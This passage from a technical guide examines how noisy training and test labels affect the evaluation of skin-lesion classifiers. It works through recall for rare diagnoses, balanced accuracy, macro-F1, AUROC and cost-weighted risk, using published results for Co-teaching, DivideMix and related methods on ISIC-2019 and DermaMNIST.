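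Three runs give exactly this ratio of standard deviation to mean when one scores zero and the other two score the same value, x. The mean is 2x/3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 4x²/9 + x²/9 + x²/9, or 2x²/3. Dividing by 2, as is usual for a sample of three, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.577x. Dividing that by the mean, 0.667x, gives 0.866.

| Result | Published recall | Three runs that would give it |
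|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching, vascular lesion | 0.39 ± 0.34 | 0, 0.585, 0.585 |
| Co-teaching, squamous cell carcinoma | 0.26 ± 0.22 | 0, 0.385, 0.385 |
| Modified filter, dermatofibroma | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 0, 0.15, 0.15 |

The runs in the last column are inferred, because the paper gives only means and standard deviations. Other sets of three values have the same ratio, for example when one run scores four times as high as each of the other two. That pattern cannot explain the "Guess %" for vascular lesions under Co-teaching, because the best run would exceed 100%. One run failing completely is the simplest explanation for all of the values, and it would also fit the feedback loop in small-loss selection, where a network either learns a rare class early or loses it altogether.

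If the inference is right, the modified filter was no better than Co-teaching on vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinomas in the runs that worked. Co-teaching's two successful runs would have averaged a recall of about 0.585 on vascular lesions and 0.385 on squamous cell carcinomas, compared with 0.57 and 0.37 for the modified filter. The whole difference in the published means would come from one failed Co-teaching run. If one of the six runs fails for reasons unrelated to the method, there is a 50% chance that it will be one of the three Co-teaching runs.

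The result for dermatofibroma is somewhat stronger. The modified filter apparently found some dermatofibroma images in two of its three runs, while Co-teaching found none in any run. But if two of the six runs would have succeeded with either method, both would be runs of the modified filter by chance one time in five. The benefit may also depend on the noise rate. At 40% noise, Khanal and colleagues got the best results when they selected no images by variance of gradients, which makes the modified filter identical to Co-teaching.

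Researchers should therefore publish the counts for every run and every rare class. A mean recall of 0.39 suggests that Co-teaching reliably finds about two-fifths of the vascular lesions, when it may find nearly three-fifths in most runs and none in others. A hospital that trains one classifier needs to know how often the method fails completely. Three runs are too few to measure this. If a method loses a class in one run out of three on average, three runs have a 30% chance of including no failure. With ten runs, the chance is below 2%.

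### Checking the recorded labels first

When the true labels are unknown, the easiest check is to count how many images with each recorded label the filter selects in every epoch. Co-teaching requires a separate count for each of its two networks. If the filter keeps no images recorded as dermatofibroma, its coverage of correctly labelled dermatofibromas must be zero. Counting in every epoch also shows when the filter stopped selecting images with that label.

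A sharp fall is only a warning sign, because even a perfect filter would discard 94% of the recorded dermatofibromas in the ISIC-2019 example. An estimate of label purity makes the count more useful. Multiplying the purity of a class by its recorded size gives the approximate number of correct labels. Coverage cannot be higher than the number of kept labels divided by this figure:

highest possible coverage of c = selected images recorded as c / estimated correct labels in c

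In the invented HAM10000 example with rare-to-common noise, 147 images are recorded as dermatofibroma and 69 of those labels are correct. If the filter keeps ten of the 147, its coverage is at most about 14%, even if all ten labels are correct. If it keeps 100, the formula gives no useful limit, so experts have to check the images.

### Re-reading kept and discarded images

Correctly labelled dermatofibromas are all among the images recorded as dermatofibroma. To estimate coverage, experts therefore do not have to search thousands of naevi, as they would to estimate the miss rate. They can proceed as follows:

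1. Choose one epoch, usually the last, and divide the images recorded as the rare diagnosis into those that the filter kept and those that it discarded.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, or take the whole group if it is small. Shuffle the images together so that the experts cannot tell which ones the filter kept.
3. Have the experts diagnose each image, and calculate the share of correct labels in each group.
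4. Multiply each share by the size of its group to estimate the number of correct labels kept and discarded.

Coverage is then the estimated number of correct labels kept, divided by the estimated number of correct labels in the kept and removed groups combined. Selection purity is the share of kept labels that are correct.

Suppose a filter keeps 42 of the 1,339 recorded dermatofibromas in the ISIC-2019 example. Experts re-read all 42 and confirm 13, so selection purity is 31%. They also re-read 200 of the 1,297 discarded images and confirm 11, or 5.5%, which suggests the filter discarded about 71 correct labels. Estimated coverage is 13 / (13 + 71), or 15%.

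Most of the uncertainty comes from the discarded images. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 200 is about 3% to 10%, which corresponds to between 40 and 124 discarded dermatofibromas. Coverage could therefore be from about 10% to 24%. This is precise enough to show that the filter discards most of the usable dermatofibromas, but not to compare two filters with coverages of 15% and 20%. Re-reading only the kept images would have shown the low purity but not the larger problem, which is the number of usable dermatofibromas discarded.

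Some datasets contain the labels needed for this. With DRTiD, for example, researchers can train a filter on the health workers' grades and use the expert grades to calculate coverage and purity for each stage of diabetic eye disease. This would show whether filters also discard rare classes when the errors are human rather than simulated.

Developers should repeat the count after correcting labels. For comparison, Khanal and colleagues tested a method that combined Co-teaching with expert relabelling, and it kept selecting the same images even after the noisy labels had been corrected. A discarded dermatofibroma may therefore still be excluded from training after its label is corrected.

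### Planting images with trusted labels

A developer can also test the filter with images whose diagnosis is certain. For example, a hospital could add 30 biopsy-confirmed dermatofibromas to the training set with the correct label, train as usual and count how many the filter keeps. If it keeps none, coverage of similar images is probably below 10%. If it keeps 15, the 95% Wilson interval for coverage is 33% to 67%.

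The planted images should come from different lesions and resemble the dermatofibromas already in the dataset. If they come from another hospital, the network may treat them differently because of the camera or lighting. Biopsied lesions may also be unrepresentative, since doctors are more likely to biopsy a lesion that looks suspicious. None of the planted images should come from the test set.

Adding images can also change the result the developer wants to measure. Thirty extra dermatofibromas would raise the number of correctly labelled ones in the ISIC-2019 example from 84 to 114. The network might then learn the class more easily, which would make coverage look better than it is without the extra images. To avoid this, experts can check a random sample of the images already labelled as dermatofibroma in the training set, and the developer can track the confirmed ones instead.

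A developer can estimate how many errors the filter lets through by planting wrong labels, for example by labelling 30 confirmed naevi as dermatofibromas and counting how many survive. Suppose the filter keeps half of the trusted dermatofibromas and a tenth of the mislabelled naevi. If it treats the other images in the same way, it keeps about 42 of the 84 correct dermatofibroma labels and 126 of the 1,255 wrong ones, a selection purity of 25%. The planted naevi should be as varied as the real errors, because a filter may catch obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones. The developer should do this test in a separate training run and discard the resulting network, since it has trained on deliberately wrong labels.

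## Scoring the classifier class by class

Counting the selected images shows what a network trained on, but the network can still fail to learn a class whose images the filter kept. A developer has to test the finished classifier on held-out images to find out which diagnoses it recognises. The usual score is overall accuracy, which barely changes when a classifier stops recognising a rare diagnosis.

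### A lost class costs one point of accuracy

ISIC-2019 contains 239 dermatofibromas among its 25,331 images, or 0.9%. Suppose a test set has the same proportions and one classifier recognises every dermatofibroma in it, while a second misses them all but gives the same answers on every other image. The second classifier's accuracy is 0.9 percentage points lower, and its balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall over the eight classes, is 100/8 or 12.5 points lower. If the first classifier also recognised every squamous cell carcinoma and vascular lesion and the second missed those too, the differences would grow to 4.4 points of accuracy and 37.5 points of balanced accuracy.

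A small gain in a common class can cancel the accuracy lost on a rare one. Naevi make up 51% of ISIC-2019, so raising naevus recall by two points adds one point of accuracy. A developer who compared the two classifiers by accuracy would prefer the one that misses every dermatofibroma.

*MONICA* (2024), a benchmark of more than 30 methods for imbalanced medical images, points out that research on everyday photographs often uses test sets with equal classes, while medical test sets usually have the same imbalance as the training data. Its own version of ISIC-2019, however, has 100 test images per class. When the largest training class had 500 times as many images as the smallest, a network with ordinary training correctly classified 78% of the test images in the two largest classes, 47% in the next three and 13% in the smallest three. Overall, it got 334 of 800 images right, or 42%. On a test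 set with the natural proportions of ISIC-2019, the same accuracy in each group would give roughly 67% overall.

### A classifier that never looks at the image

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common diagnosis. DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, a fifth of HAM10000. A fifth of HAM10000's 6,705 naevi is 1,341, so always answering "naevus" scores 1,341 / 2,005, or 66.9%.

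This assumes that the split kept the proportions of the diagnoses. *Risk-Aware Robust Learning* (Pereira and Cordeiro, 2026) supports this assumption, since it lists 392 malignant and 1,613 benign lesions in the same test set, almost exactly a fifth of each group in HAM10000.

The table compares this baseline with results from Ma and colleagues at 50% image-dependent noise. They report accuracy averaged over the last five epochs, accuracy at the epoch that scored best on a validation set with noisy labels, and accuracy at the epoch that scored best on the test set.

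| Method | Last five epochs | Epoch chosen on noisy validation labels | Best epoch on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 55.4% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Co-teaching | 65.7% | 66.2% | 70.1% |
| DivideMix | 66.9% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| DISC | 68.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Always "naevus" | 66.9% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

In the first column, Co-teaching appears to gain ten points over ordinary training, or about 205 more correct images, but it still scores slightly lower than a program that does not use the image. DISC beats that program by 1.3 points, or about 26 images, and its standard deviation over three runs is 1.2 points.

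The gain also depends on when training stops. Ordinary training and Co-teaching perform equally well when the epoch is chosen on the noisy validation set. Ordinary training loses most of its accuracy late, as the network memorises wrong labels, so the ten-point gain appears only when a developer trains to the end. The last column shows each network's best score at any epoch, but choosing that epoch requires the test labels.

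A network that labels every image a naevus would have an accuracy of 66.9%, but one that recognised 85% of the naevi and 30% of everything else would score almost the same. Explaining the gain in accuracy therefore requires the results for each class. Ma and colleagues found that the filters Co-teaching, CoDis and DISC raised overall accuracy and did better than ordinary training on naevi, but did worse in most of the other classes.

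DivideMix is not in that comparison. Its accuracy stays within 0.1 points of the baseline in all three columns, as one would expect if it classified nearly every lesion as a naevus, but only its per-class results could confirm this. Ma and colleagues also rank the methods in LNMBench by overall accuracy, so a method can rank highly by doing well on the common classes.

The baseline accuracy depends on the mix of diagnoses in the test set. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) used 5,403 naevi and 614 melanomas from HAM10000. Always answering "naevus" would score about 90% on that mix. The researchers set aside 200 images of each diagnosis for testing, and on those the same answer would score 50%.

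### The confusion table

A confusion table gives the number of test images for each combination of true label and predicted diagnosis. All the other measures that use final diagnoses are calculated from it. The table below shows two invented classifiers tested on the same 1,000 images. Classifier A is the example used earlier to explain recall and precision, and classifier B is new.

| True label | A: naevus | A: melanoma | A: dermatofibroma | B: naevus | B: melanoma | B: dermatofibroma |
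|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus (900) | 880 | 18 | 2 | 800 | 40 | 60 |
| Melanoma (80) | 24 | 56 | 0 | 16 | 60 | 4 |
| Dermatofibroma (20) | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The table shows which class the classifier assigned to each missed case. Classifier A misclassifies 18 dermatofibromas, 15 of them as naevi, which is a reason to check the training data for dermatofibromas recorded as naevi. The table also separates errors with different consequences. Classifying a dermatofibroma as a melanoma may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while classifying a melanoma as a naevus may delay treatment.

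Many papers print each cell as a percentage of its row instead of a count. A cell of 10% can mean 2 images out of 20 or 200 out of 2,000, and the reader cannot calculate precision without the class sizes. Some papers put the true labels in the columns instead of the rows.

A published confusion table can also show that a classifier did not neglect rare classes. *Automated Early Detection of Skin Cancer Using a CNN-ViT-Attention-Based Hybrid Model* (Kanat, Kesim Onal and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% accuracy on a fifth of HAM10000. The remaining errors, about 98, could have included every dermatofibroma and vascular lesion in the test set, but the paper's table shows that the classifier missed only one dermatofibroma and no vascular lesions. These recalls would be inflated if images of the same lesion were in both the training and test sets.

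A developer cannot make such a table from the official ISIC-2019 test set. Steppan and Hanke (2021) explain in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* that the labels of its 8,238 images are not public and that an automatic system scores the predictions. The set also includes an extra class absent from the training data. Researchers who want results for each diagnosis must therefore hold out some of the 25,331 training images.

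### Scores for one class and averages over all of them

The next table scores both classifiers and adds a program that always answers "naevus".

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Always "naevus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.8% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| Naevus recall | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Melanoma recall | 70% | 75% | 0% |
| Dermatofibroma recall | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Dermatofibroma precision | 50% | 18% | undefined |
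| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 78% | 33% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Worst-class recall | 10% | 70% | 0% |

Classifier B finds 14 of the 20 dermatofibromas and more melanomas than A, yet its accuracy is lower than that of the baseline program, which ignores the image. A classifier may therefore be useful even if its accuracy is below the baseline, and matching the baseline doesn't prove that it has any skill.

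**Per-class recall** is the most direct test for neglect, but it does not count false alarms. A classifier that called every lesion a dermatofibroma would have 100% recall for that class, so recall has to be paired with a measure that counts false alarms.

**Precision** measures something recall leaves out, the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct. Classifier B calls 78 lesions dermatofibromas and is right about 14, a precision of 18%. Precision depends heavily on how common each diagnosis is in the test set. If the test set had 300 images of each diagnosis and B made errors at the same rates, it would correctly identify 210 dermatofibromas and raise 35 false alarms, for a precision of 86%. A test set with equal classes is convenient for comparing recalls, but its precision figures do not apply to a clinic where one of the diagnoses is rare.

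**Balanced accuracy** combines the recalls of all K classes:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ recall of c

Balanced accuracy counts every class equally, whatever its size. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that a program that ignores the image scores exactly 1/K, where K is the number of classes. On DermaMNIST, which has seven classes, a program that always answers "naevus" therefore has a balanced accuracy of 14.3% but an accuracy of 66.9%.

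The average can still be high when a classifier misses a whole class, especially if there are many classes. With 26 classes, missing one entirely lowers the average by at most 3.8 points. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists further weaknesses of balanced accuracy. The metric does not respond to changes in precision, cannot treat some confusions as worse than others, and can be identical for classifiers with different sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that the classifier correctly calls negative.

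A reported "average" may also be taken over groups of classes rather than individual classes. *MONICA* averages the scores of its three groups, which gives 45.8% for the network with 334 correct answers out of 800. The plain average over the eight classes is 41.8%. The two differ because the group of large classes contains two diagnoses and the other groups contain three each.

**Macro-F1** averages a score that combines recall and precision:

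F1 of c = 2 × images of c classified as c / (all test images of c + all images classified as c)

macro-F1 = (1/K) Σ F1 of c

F1 is high only if both recall and precision are high, so macro-F1 penalises a classifier that finds rare cases by raising many false alarms. Very different classifiers can therefore get similar scores. A and B differ by only 0.01, although B finds seven times as many dermatofibromas. Macro-F1 also changes with the class proportions in the test set, because precision does. If a classifier never predicts a class, its precision for that class is undefined, but the formula above gives an F1 of zero.

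A score reported only as "F1" may be for a single class. In Pereira and Cordeiro's test of ordinary training with correct labels, the published F1 of 0.636 matches the F1 of the malignant class alone. The macro-F1 calculated from the same results is 0.77.

**Worst-class recall** is the lowest of the per-class recalls. It is zero if the classifier fails to recognise every test image of even one class, regardless of the number of classes. A report should name the class, since it may be dermatofibroma for one classifier and melanoma for another. Like any per-class recall, it may be low because the class has few test images or the diagnosis is hard to recognise, rather than because labels are wrong.

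### Scores that do not depend on the cut-off

The measures so far judge the classifier's final answer, which is normally the diagnosis with the highest probability. A network may have learned to recognise dermatofibromas and still never give that answer, because naevus always gets a higher probability. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, can reveal this. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the probability of one class, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

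AUROC of c = the chance that a random image of c gets a higher probability for c than a random image of another class

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a network gives every dermatofibroma a probability of 0.20 for dermatofibroma and 0.70 for naevus, and gives no other lesion more than 0.10 for dermatofibroma. Its AUROC for dermatofibroma is 1, but its recall is zero. The network has learned the class, and a lower cut-off for dermatofibroma would recover every case. If the AUROC were 0.5, changing the cut-off would not help, because the network's scores would separate dermatofibromas from other lesions no better than chance.

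A high AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is ready to use. A classifier with a high AUROC can also raise more false alarms than correct ones for a rare class. DermaMNIST's test set has roughly 23 dermatofibromas. A cut-off that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the other lesions would give about 21 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 17%.

### Putting a price on each error

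None of these measures asks how much harm an error does. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, recommend a measure called expected cost when some confusions are worse than others. The developer assigns a cost to each wrong cell of the confusion table, multiplies it by the number of images in the cell, adds up the results and divides by the number of test images. With two classes, this is the cost-weighted risk that Pereira and Cordeiro use:

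risk = (cost of a miss × missed cases + cost of a false alarm × false alarms) / all test images

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both special cases of a weighted error score. Accuracy gives every error a weight of 1. Balanced accuracy gives an error more weight the rarer the true class is, so in ISIC-2019 a missed dermatofibroma counts as much as 54 missed naevi or 19 missed melanomas. These weights depend only on the class sizes, and few doctors would consider missing one dermatofibroma, which is benign, as bad as missing 19 melanomas.

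In Pereira and Cordeiro's test set, balanced accuracy counts one missed malignant lesion as much as 4.1 false alarms (1,613/392). They set the ratio at 20 instead, as a representative value for serious disease screening, and acknowledge that no ratio is generally agreed on.

### Co-teaching misses more malignant lesions

Pereira and Cordeiro grouped the DermaMNIST diagnoses into malignant (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis) and benign (the other four). They flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels at random, left the validation and test labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with each method. The methods were ordinary training, Co-teaching, DivideMix, UNICON (a version of DivideMix that selects images evenly across classes) and a "GMM filter", which adds DivideMix's two-curve test to ordinary training and discards the images that fail it. They also tested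 each method with cost-weighted training.

The table gives the results without cost weighting. The missed lesions, false alarms and risks are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity, and rounding may shift a count by one.

| Wrong labels | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Missed, of 392 malignant | False alarms, of 1,613 benign | Risk at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
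| 0% | Ordinary training | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.791 | 114 | 204 | 1.24 |
| 20% | Ordinary training | 0.686 | 0.769 | 0.728 | 123 | 372 | 1.41 |
| 20% | Co-teaching | 0.617 | 0.857 | 0.737 | 150 | 231 | 1.61 |
| 20% | GMM filter | 0.758 | 0.711 | 0.734 | 95 | 466 | 1.18 |
| 40% | Ordinary training | 0.849 | 0.436 | 0.643 | 59 | 910 | 1.04 |
| 40% | Co-teaching | 0.508 | 0.793 | 0.650 | 193 | 334 | 2.09 |
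| 40% | GMM filter | 0.760 | 0.591 | 0.676 | 94 | 659 | 1.27 |
| 40% | DivideMix | 0.980 | 0.471 | 0.725 | 8 | 853 | 0.51 |
| any | Call every lesion malignant | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1,613 | 0.80 |
| any | Call every lesion benign | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 392 | 0 | 3.91 |

At 20% noise, Co-teaching has a higher balanced accuracy than ordinary training. It misses 27 more malignant lesions but raises 141 fewer false alarms, or 5.2 fewer for each extra miss. Co-teaching is therefore better if a miss is less than 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is more. Balanced accuracy favors Co-teaching because it counts a miss as 4.1 times as bad. Developers can report the break-even ratio of 5.2 and let doctors judge how much worse a miss is, rather than defend a particular figure such as 20.

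The GMM filter and Co-teaching differ by only 0.003 in balanced accuracy at 20% noise, yet Co-teaching misses 150 malignant lesions and the GMM filter misses 95. Filtering does not always lower sensitivity, because its effect depends on how the filter chooses images and, at least in part, on where the cut-off is set.

The AUROC results suggest that the cut-off matters. At 20% noise, Co-teaching reaches 0.843 and ordinary training 0.798, so Co-teaching ranks the lesions better overall. Lowering its cut-off would find more malignant lesions but also raise more false alarms. It might well still find more malignant lesions than ordinary training with fewer false alarms, though a higher AUROC does not guarantee this at every cut-off. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm and the probabilities are accurate, the least harmful rule on average is to call a lesion malignant whenever its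 probability of malignancy exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

### When a collapse lowers the risk

When 40% of the training labels are wrong, ordinary training produces a network that calls 62% of test lesions malignant, although only 20% are. Compared with training on correct labels, misses fall from 114 to 59 and false alarms rise from 204 to 910. If a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the risk falls from 1.24 to 1.04, so by this measure the network appears to improve when trained on the noisy labels.

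Pereira and Cordeiro call this a prediction collapse and warn against reading the risk without the two error counts. Calling every lesion malignant has a risk of only 0.80, lower than that of ordinary training with correct labels. At such a high cost ratio, a classifier that ignores the image is hard to beat. Any report of cost-weighted risk should therefore include, for each class, the risk of always predicting that class.

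The noise probably caused part of the shift. The training set has 5,641 benign and 1,366 malignant images. Flipping 40% of the labels in each group leaves about 820 correct malignant labels and adds about 2,256 wrong ones, so the share of images labeled malignant rises from 19% to 44%. A network that learned these proportions would classify more lesions as malignant. Ordinary training did not collapse this way on the binary version of PathMNIST, which Pereira and Cordeiro attribute to that dataset's much larger training set.

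The PathMNIST results also show that Co-teaching does not always reduce sensitivity. At 20% noise, its sensitivity was 0.857, compared with 0.816 for ordinary training. At 40% noise, however, Co-teaching missed more of the 1,654 malignant images, about 374 compared with about 308 for ordinary training. Co-teaching's balanced accuracy was again slightly higher, at 0.870 compared with 0.868.

In the published table, the rows for DivideMix and UNICON are identical in all five measures on DermaMNIST at 0% and 20% noise, and on PathMNIST at 40%. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places so often, so a copying error or a fault in the code is more likely. On PathMNIST without noise, DivideMix has a published F1 of 0.463, but its sensitivity and specificity imply an F1 of about 0.85. The DivideMix and UNICON results should not count as two independent findings until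 someone has rerun them. The figures for ordinary training and Co-teaching on DermaMNIST are consistent with one another, but they are published without a measure of the spread between runs.

Grouping the diagnoses also limits what the experiment can show about rare ones. The test set has about 65 actinic keratoses, and a network that missed all of them could still have 83% sensitivity for the malignant group. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions are both in the benign group, so a network can score perfectly without being able to tell either from a naevus.

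### A minimum report

Maier-Hein and colleagues drew up their recommendations with 73 experts over several rounds of voting and revision. For classifiers that assign one diagnosis to an image, they propose four steps:

1. Choose one measure that covers all the classes. Use expected cost if some confusions are worse than others, and otherwise accuracy, balanced accuracy or Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of the agreement between predicted and true labels), depending on how common the classes are.
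2. Score each class separately against all the others, for example with F1.
3. Add a measure for each class that does not depend on the cut-off, normally AUROC.
4. If doctors will rely on the probabilities themselves, check that they are accurate. Of the lesions given an 80% chance of melanoma, about 80% should be melanomas.

The recommendations warn that a single score for all classes can hide poor results in one of them, but they make the second step optional and always recommend the third. For rare diagnoses, the second step should be compulsory and include recall, because a class can have an excellent AUROC even if the classifier never predicts it.

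The table below is a minimum report for Co-teaching on DermaMNIST with 20% wrong labels. It includes ordinary training on the same noisy labels, to show what the method changed, and ordinary training on correct labels, to show how much the noise reduced recall. All the figures are taken or calculated from Pereira and Cordeiro's results.

| Item | Ordinary training, correct labels | Ordinary training, 20% wrong | Co-teaching, 20% wrong |
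|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions found, of 392 | 278 (71%) | 269 (69%) | 242 (62%) |
| Benign lesions recognised, of 1,613 | 1,409 (87%) | 1,241 (77%) | 1,382 (86%) |
| Precision, malignant | 58% | 42% | 51% |
| Precision, benign | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy (always "benign": 80.4%) | 84.1% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (always "benign": 0.500) | 0.791 | 0.728 | 0.737 |
| Macro-F1 (always "benign": 0.446) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
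| Worst-class recall | malignant, 71% | malignant, 69% | malignant, 62% |
| AUROC | 0.897 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Risk at 20 to 1 (always "malignant": 0.80) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Recall for each of the seven diagnoses | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Spread between runs | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| How the tested epoch was chosen | not reported | not reported | not reported |

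On the noisy labels, Co-teaching scores higher than ordinary training on accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC, but it misses 27 more malignant lesions. Readers of a paper that reported only those four metrics would not see this. With more than two diagnoses, the table needs to list the recall and precision for each, next to the number of test images.

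## When the test labels are wrong or the rare cases few

Per-class recall can mislead in two ways, both of which are worst for the smallest classes. If some test labels are wrong, some correct predictions are counted as errors. If the test set has only a few dozen cases of a diagnosis, a few lucky or unlucky predictions can decide its recall.

### What recall measures on a noisy test set

A developer with wrong test labels calculates recall over the images recorded as dermatofibroma, and some of those show something else. On these images, the classifier gets credit only if it wrongly answers "dermatofibroma". If the errors depend only on the true class, so that one flip table describes them, measured recall is a weighted mix:

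measured recall of c = purity of c × true recall of c + (1 − purity of c) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate here is the share of images wrongly recorded as c that the classifier also assigns to c. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) bases its analysis of two-class problems on the same mixture.

A perfect classifier has a true recall of 100% and no false alarms, so its measured recall equals the label purity of the class. The table shows the result for a test set with the class proportions of ISIC-2019 and 5% uniform label noise.

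| Diagnosis | Images in ISIC-2019 | Measured recall of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 12,875 | 99% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 97% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 95% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 94% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 82% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 77% |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 57% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 56% |

The classifier makes no mistakes, yet it appears to miss 44% of the dermatofibromas. Its measured accuracy is 95% and its measured balanced accuracy is 82%. Low measured recall on a rare class may therefore come from errors in the test labels, and a developer should compare it with the purity of the class as well as with 100%.

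The chest X-rays in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) show the same effect with a more common finding. Radiologists had re-read all 26,684 images for signs of pneumonia. The noisy labels came mostly from software, plus some that the researchers flipped at random. About 87% of the noisy labels were right, but only 3,956 of the 5,252 images recorded as positive were truly positive. A perfect classifier tested on those labels would have a measured sensitivity of 75%.

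Rare-to-common noise distorts precision instead. Suppose 40% of the dermatofibromas are recorded as naevi and there are no other errors. Every recorded dermatofibroma is real, so measured recall is correct. But the classifier's correct answers on the mislabelled 40% are counted as false alarms, so even a perfect classifier has a measured precision of 60%.

Label errors that depend on the image can also make recall look too high. If labellers record the dermatofibromas that look like naevi as naevi, recall for dermatofibroma is measured only on the easier ones. A classifier trained on labels from the same source may also learn the labellers' mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct.

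### When a noisy test still ranks classifiers correctly

A noisy test set can give the wrong scores and still put classifiers in the right order. Menon and colleagues proved that balanced accuracy has this property when there are two classes and the errors depend only on the true class:

measured balanced accuracy = (1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of wrong labels among the images recorded as diseased, and β is the share among those recorded as healthy. When measured sensitivity and measured specificity are added, true sensitivity has a weight of 1 − α from measured sensitivity and −β from measured specificity, while true specificity has a weight of 1 − β from measured specificity and −α from measured sensitivity. Both weights come to 1 − α − β, so the noise shrinks every classifier's sum by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount. As long as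 α + β is below 1, the ranking of the classifiers cannot change. AUROC follows the same formula. Among weighted sums of the two error rates, only the equally weighted one preserves the ranking under every noise pattern of this kind.

Wrong test labels shrink the differences between classifiers. On Pereira and Cordeiro's clean test labels, Co-teaching had a balanced accuracy of 0.737 and ordinary training 0.728. If 20% of those labels had been wrong, the expected scores would have been 0.603 and 0.599. The order is the same, but chance could easily reverse a gap of 0.004 on 2,005 images.

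The guarantee does not hold for balanced accuracy over eight classes. In the ISIC-2019 example with 5% noise, suppose a new classifier raises dermatofibroma recall by ten points but misclassifies another 8% of naevi as melanomas. True balanced accuracy rises by 0.25 points, but measured balanced accuracy falls by about 0.27 points, because measured recall reflects nearly all of the loss on naevi and only 56% of the gain on dermatofibromas.

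Image-dependent noise breaks the guarantee even with two classes, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed. Balanced accuracy is highest when a classifier calls an image rare whenever the probability of the rare condition exceeds that condition's share of all cases. Suppose an image's label is wrong with probability f, whichever condition it shows. A cut-off of t on the true probability then corresponds to this cut-off on the recorded probability:

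t + f × (1 − 2t)

For a condition that makes up 1% of cases, the right cut-off is about 6% for an image with a 5% chance of a wrong label, and about 21% for one with a 20% chance. A developer cannot find the classifier with the best true balanced accuracy without knowing f, the chance of a wrong label, for every image. The term with f disappears only when t is 0.5, the cut-off that maximises overall accuracy.

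AUROC needs an extra condition. The best ranking stays the best if labels are wrong most often where the true diagnosis is most uncertain, and if the error rates of the two classes differ in a suitably regular way. This plausibly describes human readers, but not software that mislabels clear images, as happened with emphysema in ChestX-ray14.

These results concern the best possible classifier, and a test set with wrong labels can still rank two ordinary classifiers in the wrong order. Bernhardt and colleagues trained two networks on 10,000 everyday photographs and tested them on 50,000, with 40% of the labels wrong in both sets. One network used Co-teaching, and the other was self-supervised, meaning it first learned visual features from images without labels.

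| Noise | Network | True accuracy | On noisy labels | After relabelling 10% | After relabelling 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Uniform | Self-supervised | 80.2% | 48.9% | 58.5% | 67.4% |
| Image-dependent | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Image-dependent | Self-supervised | 65.8% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

With image-dependent noise, the network that was four points worse appeared slightly better. The researchers had given it weak protection against memorising labels and expected it to do badly, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Relabelling the 10% of test images that a model ranked as most suspicious was just enough to restore the correct order. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels.

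### Correcting the scores with a flip table

A developer who knows the flip table can try to undo the noise in the confusion table. Zhang and Agarwal (2024), in *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, prove that the confusion table for the recorded labels is, on average, the flip table multiplied by the true confusion table. Multiplying by the inverse of the flip table therefore gives an estimate of the true one. For uniform noise with error rate p and K classes, the calculation is short. In any group of M images:

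true cases of c = [images recorded as c − pM/(K − 1)] / [1 − pK/(K − 1)]

Suppose the test set is a fifth of ISIC-2019, or 5,066 images, with 5% label noise. In it, 81 images are labeled dermatofibroma, and the classifier predicts dermatofibroma for 60 images, including 30 of those 81. Measured recall is 30/81, or 37%. The formula gives an estimated 47.5 true dermatofibromas in the test set, of which the classifier found an estimated 31.4, so corrected recall is 66%.

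The correction is sensitive to small errors because nearly half of the 81 recorded dermatofibromas are expected to be mislabelled. If the developer assumes 4% noise instead of 5%, corrected recall becomes 57%. At 6% it is 78%, and at 10% it is 338%, which is impossible. Even with the right error rate, the number of recorded dermatofibromas could vary by chance from about 69 to 93. With the other counts unchanged, corrected recall would be about 90% at 69 and about 52% at 93. The same errors hardly affect corrected recall for naevi.

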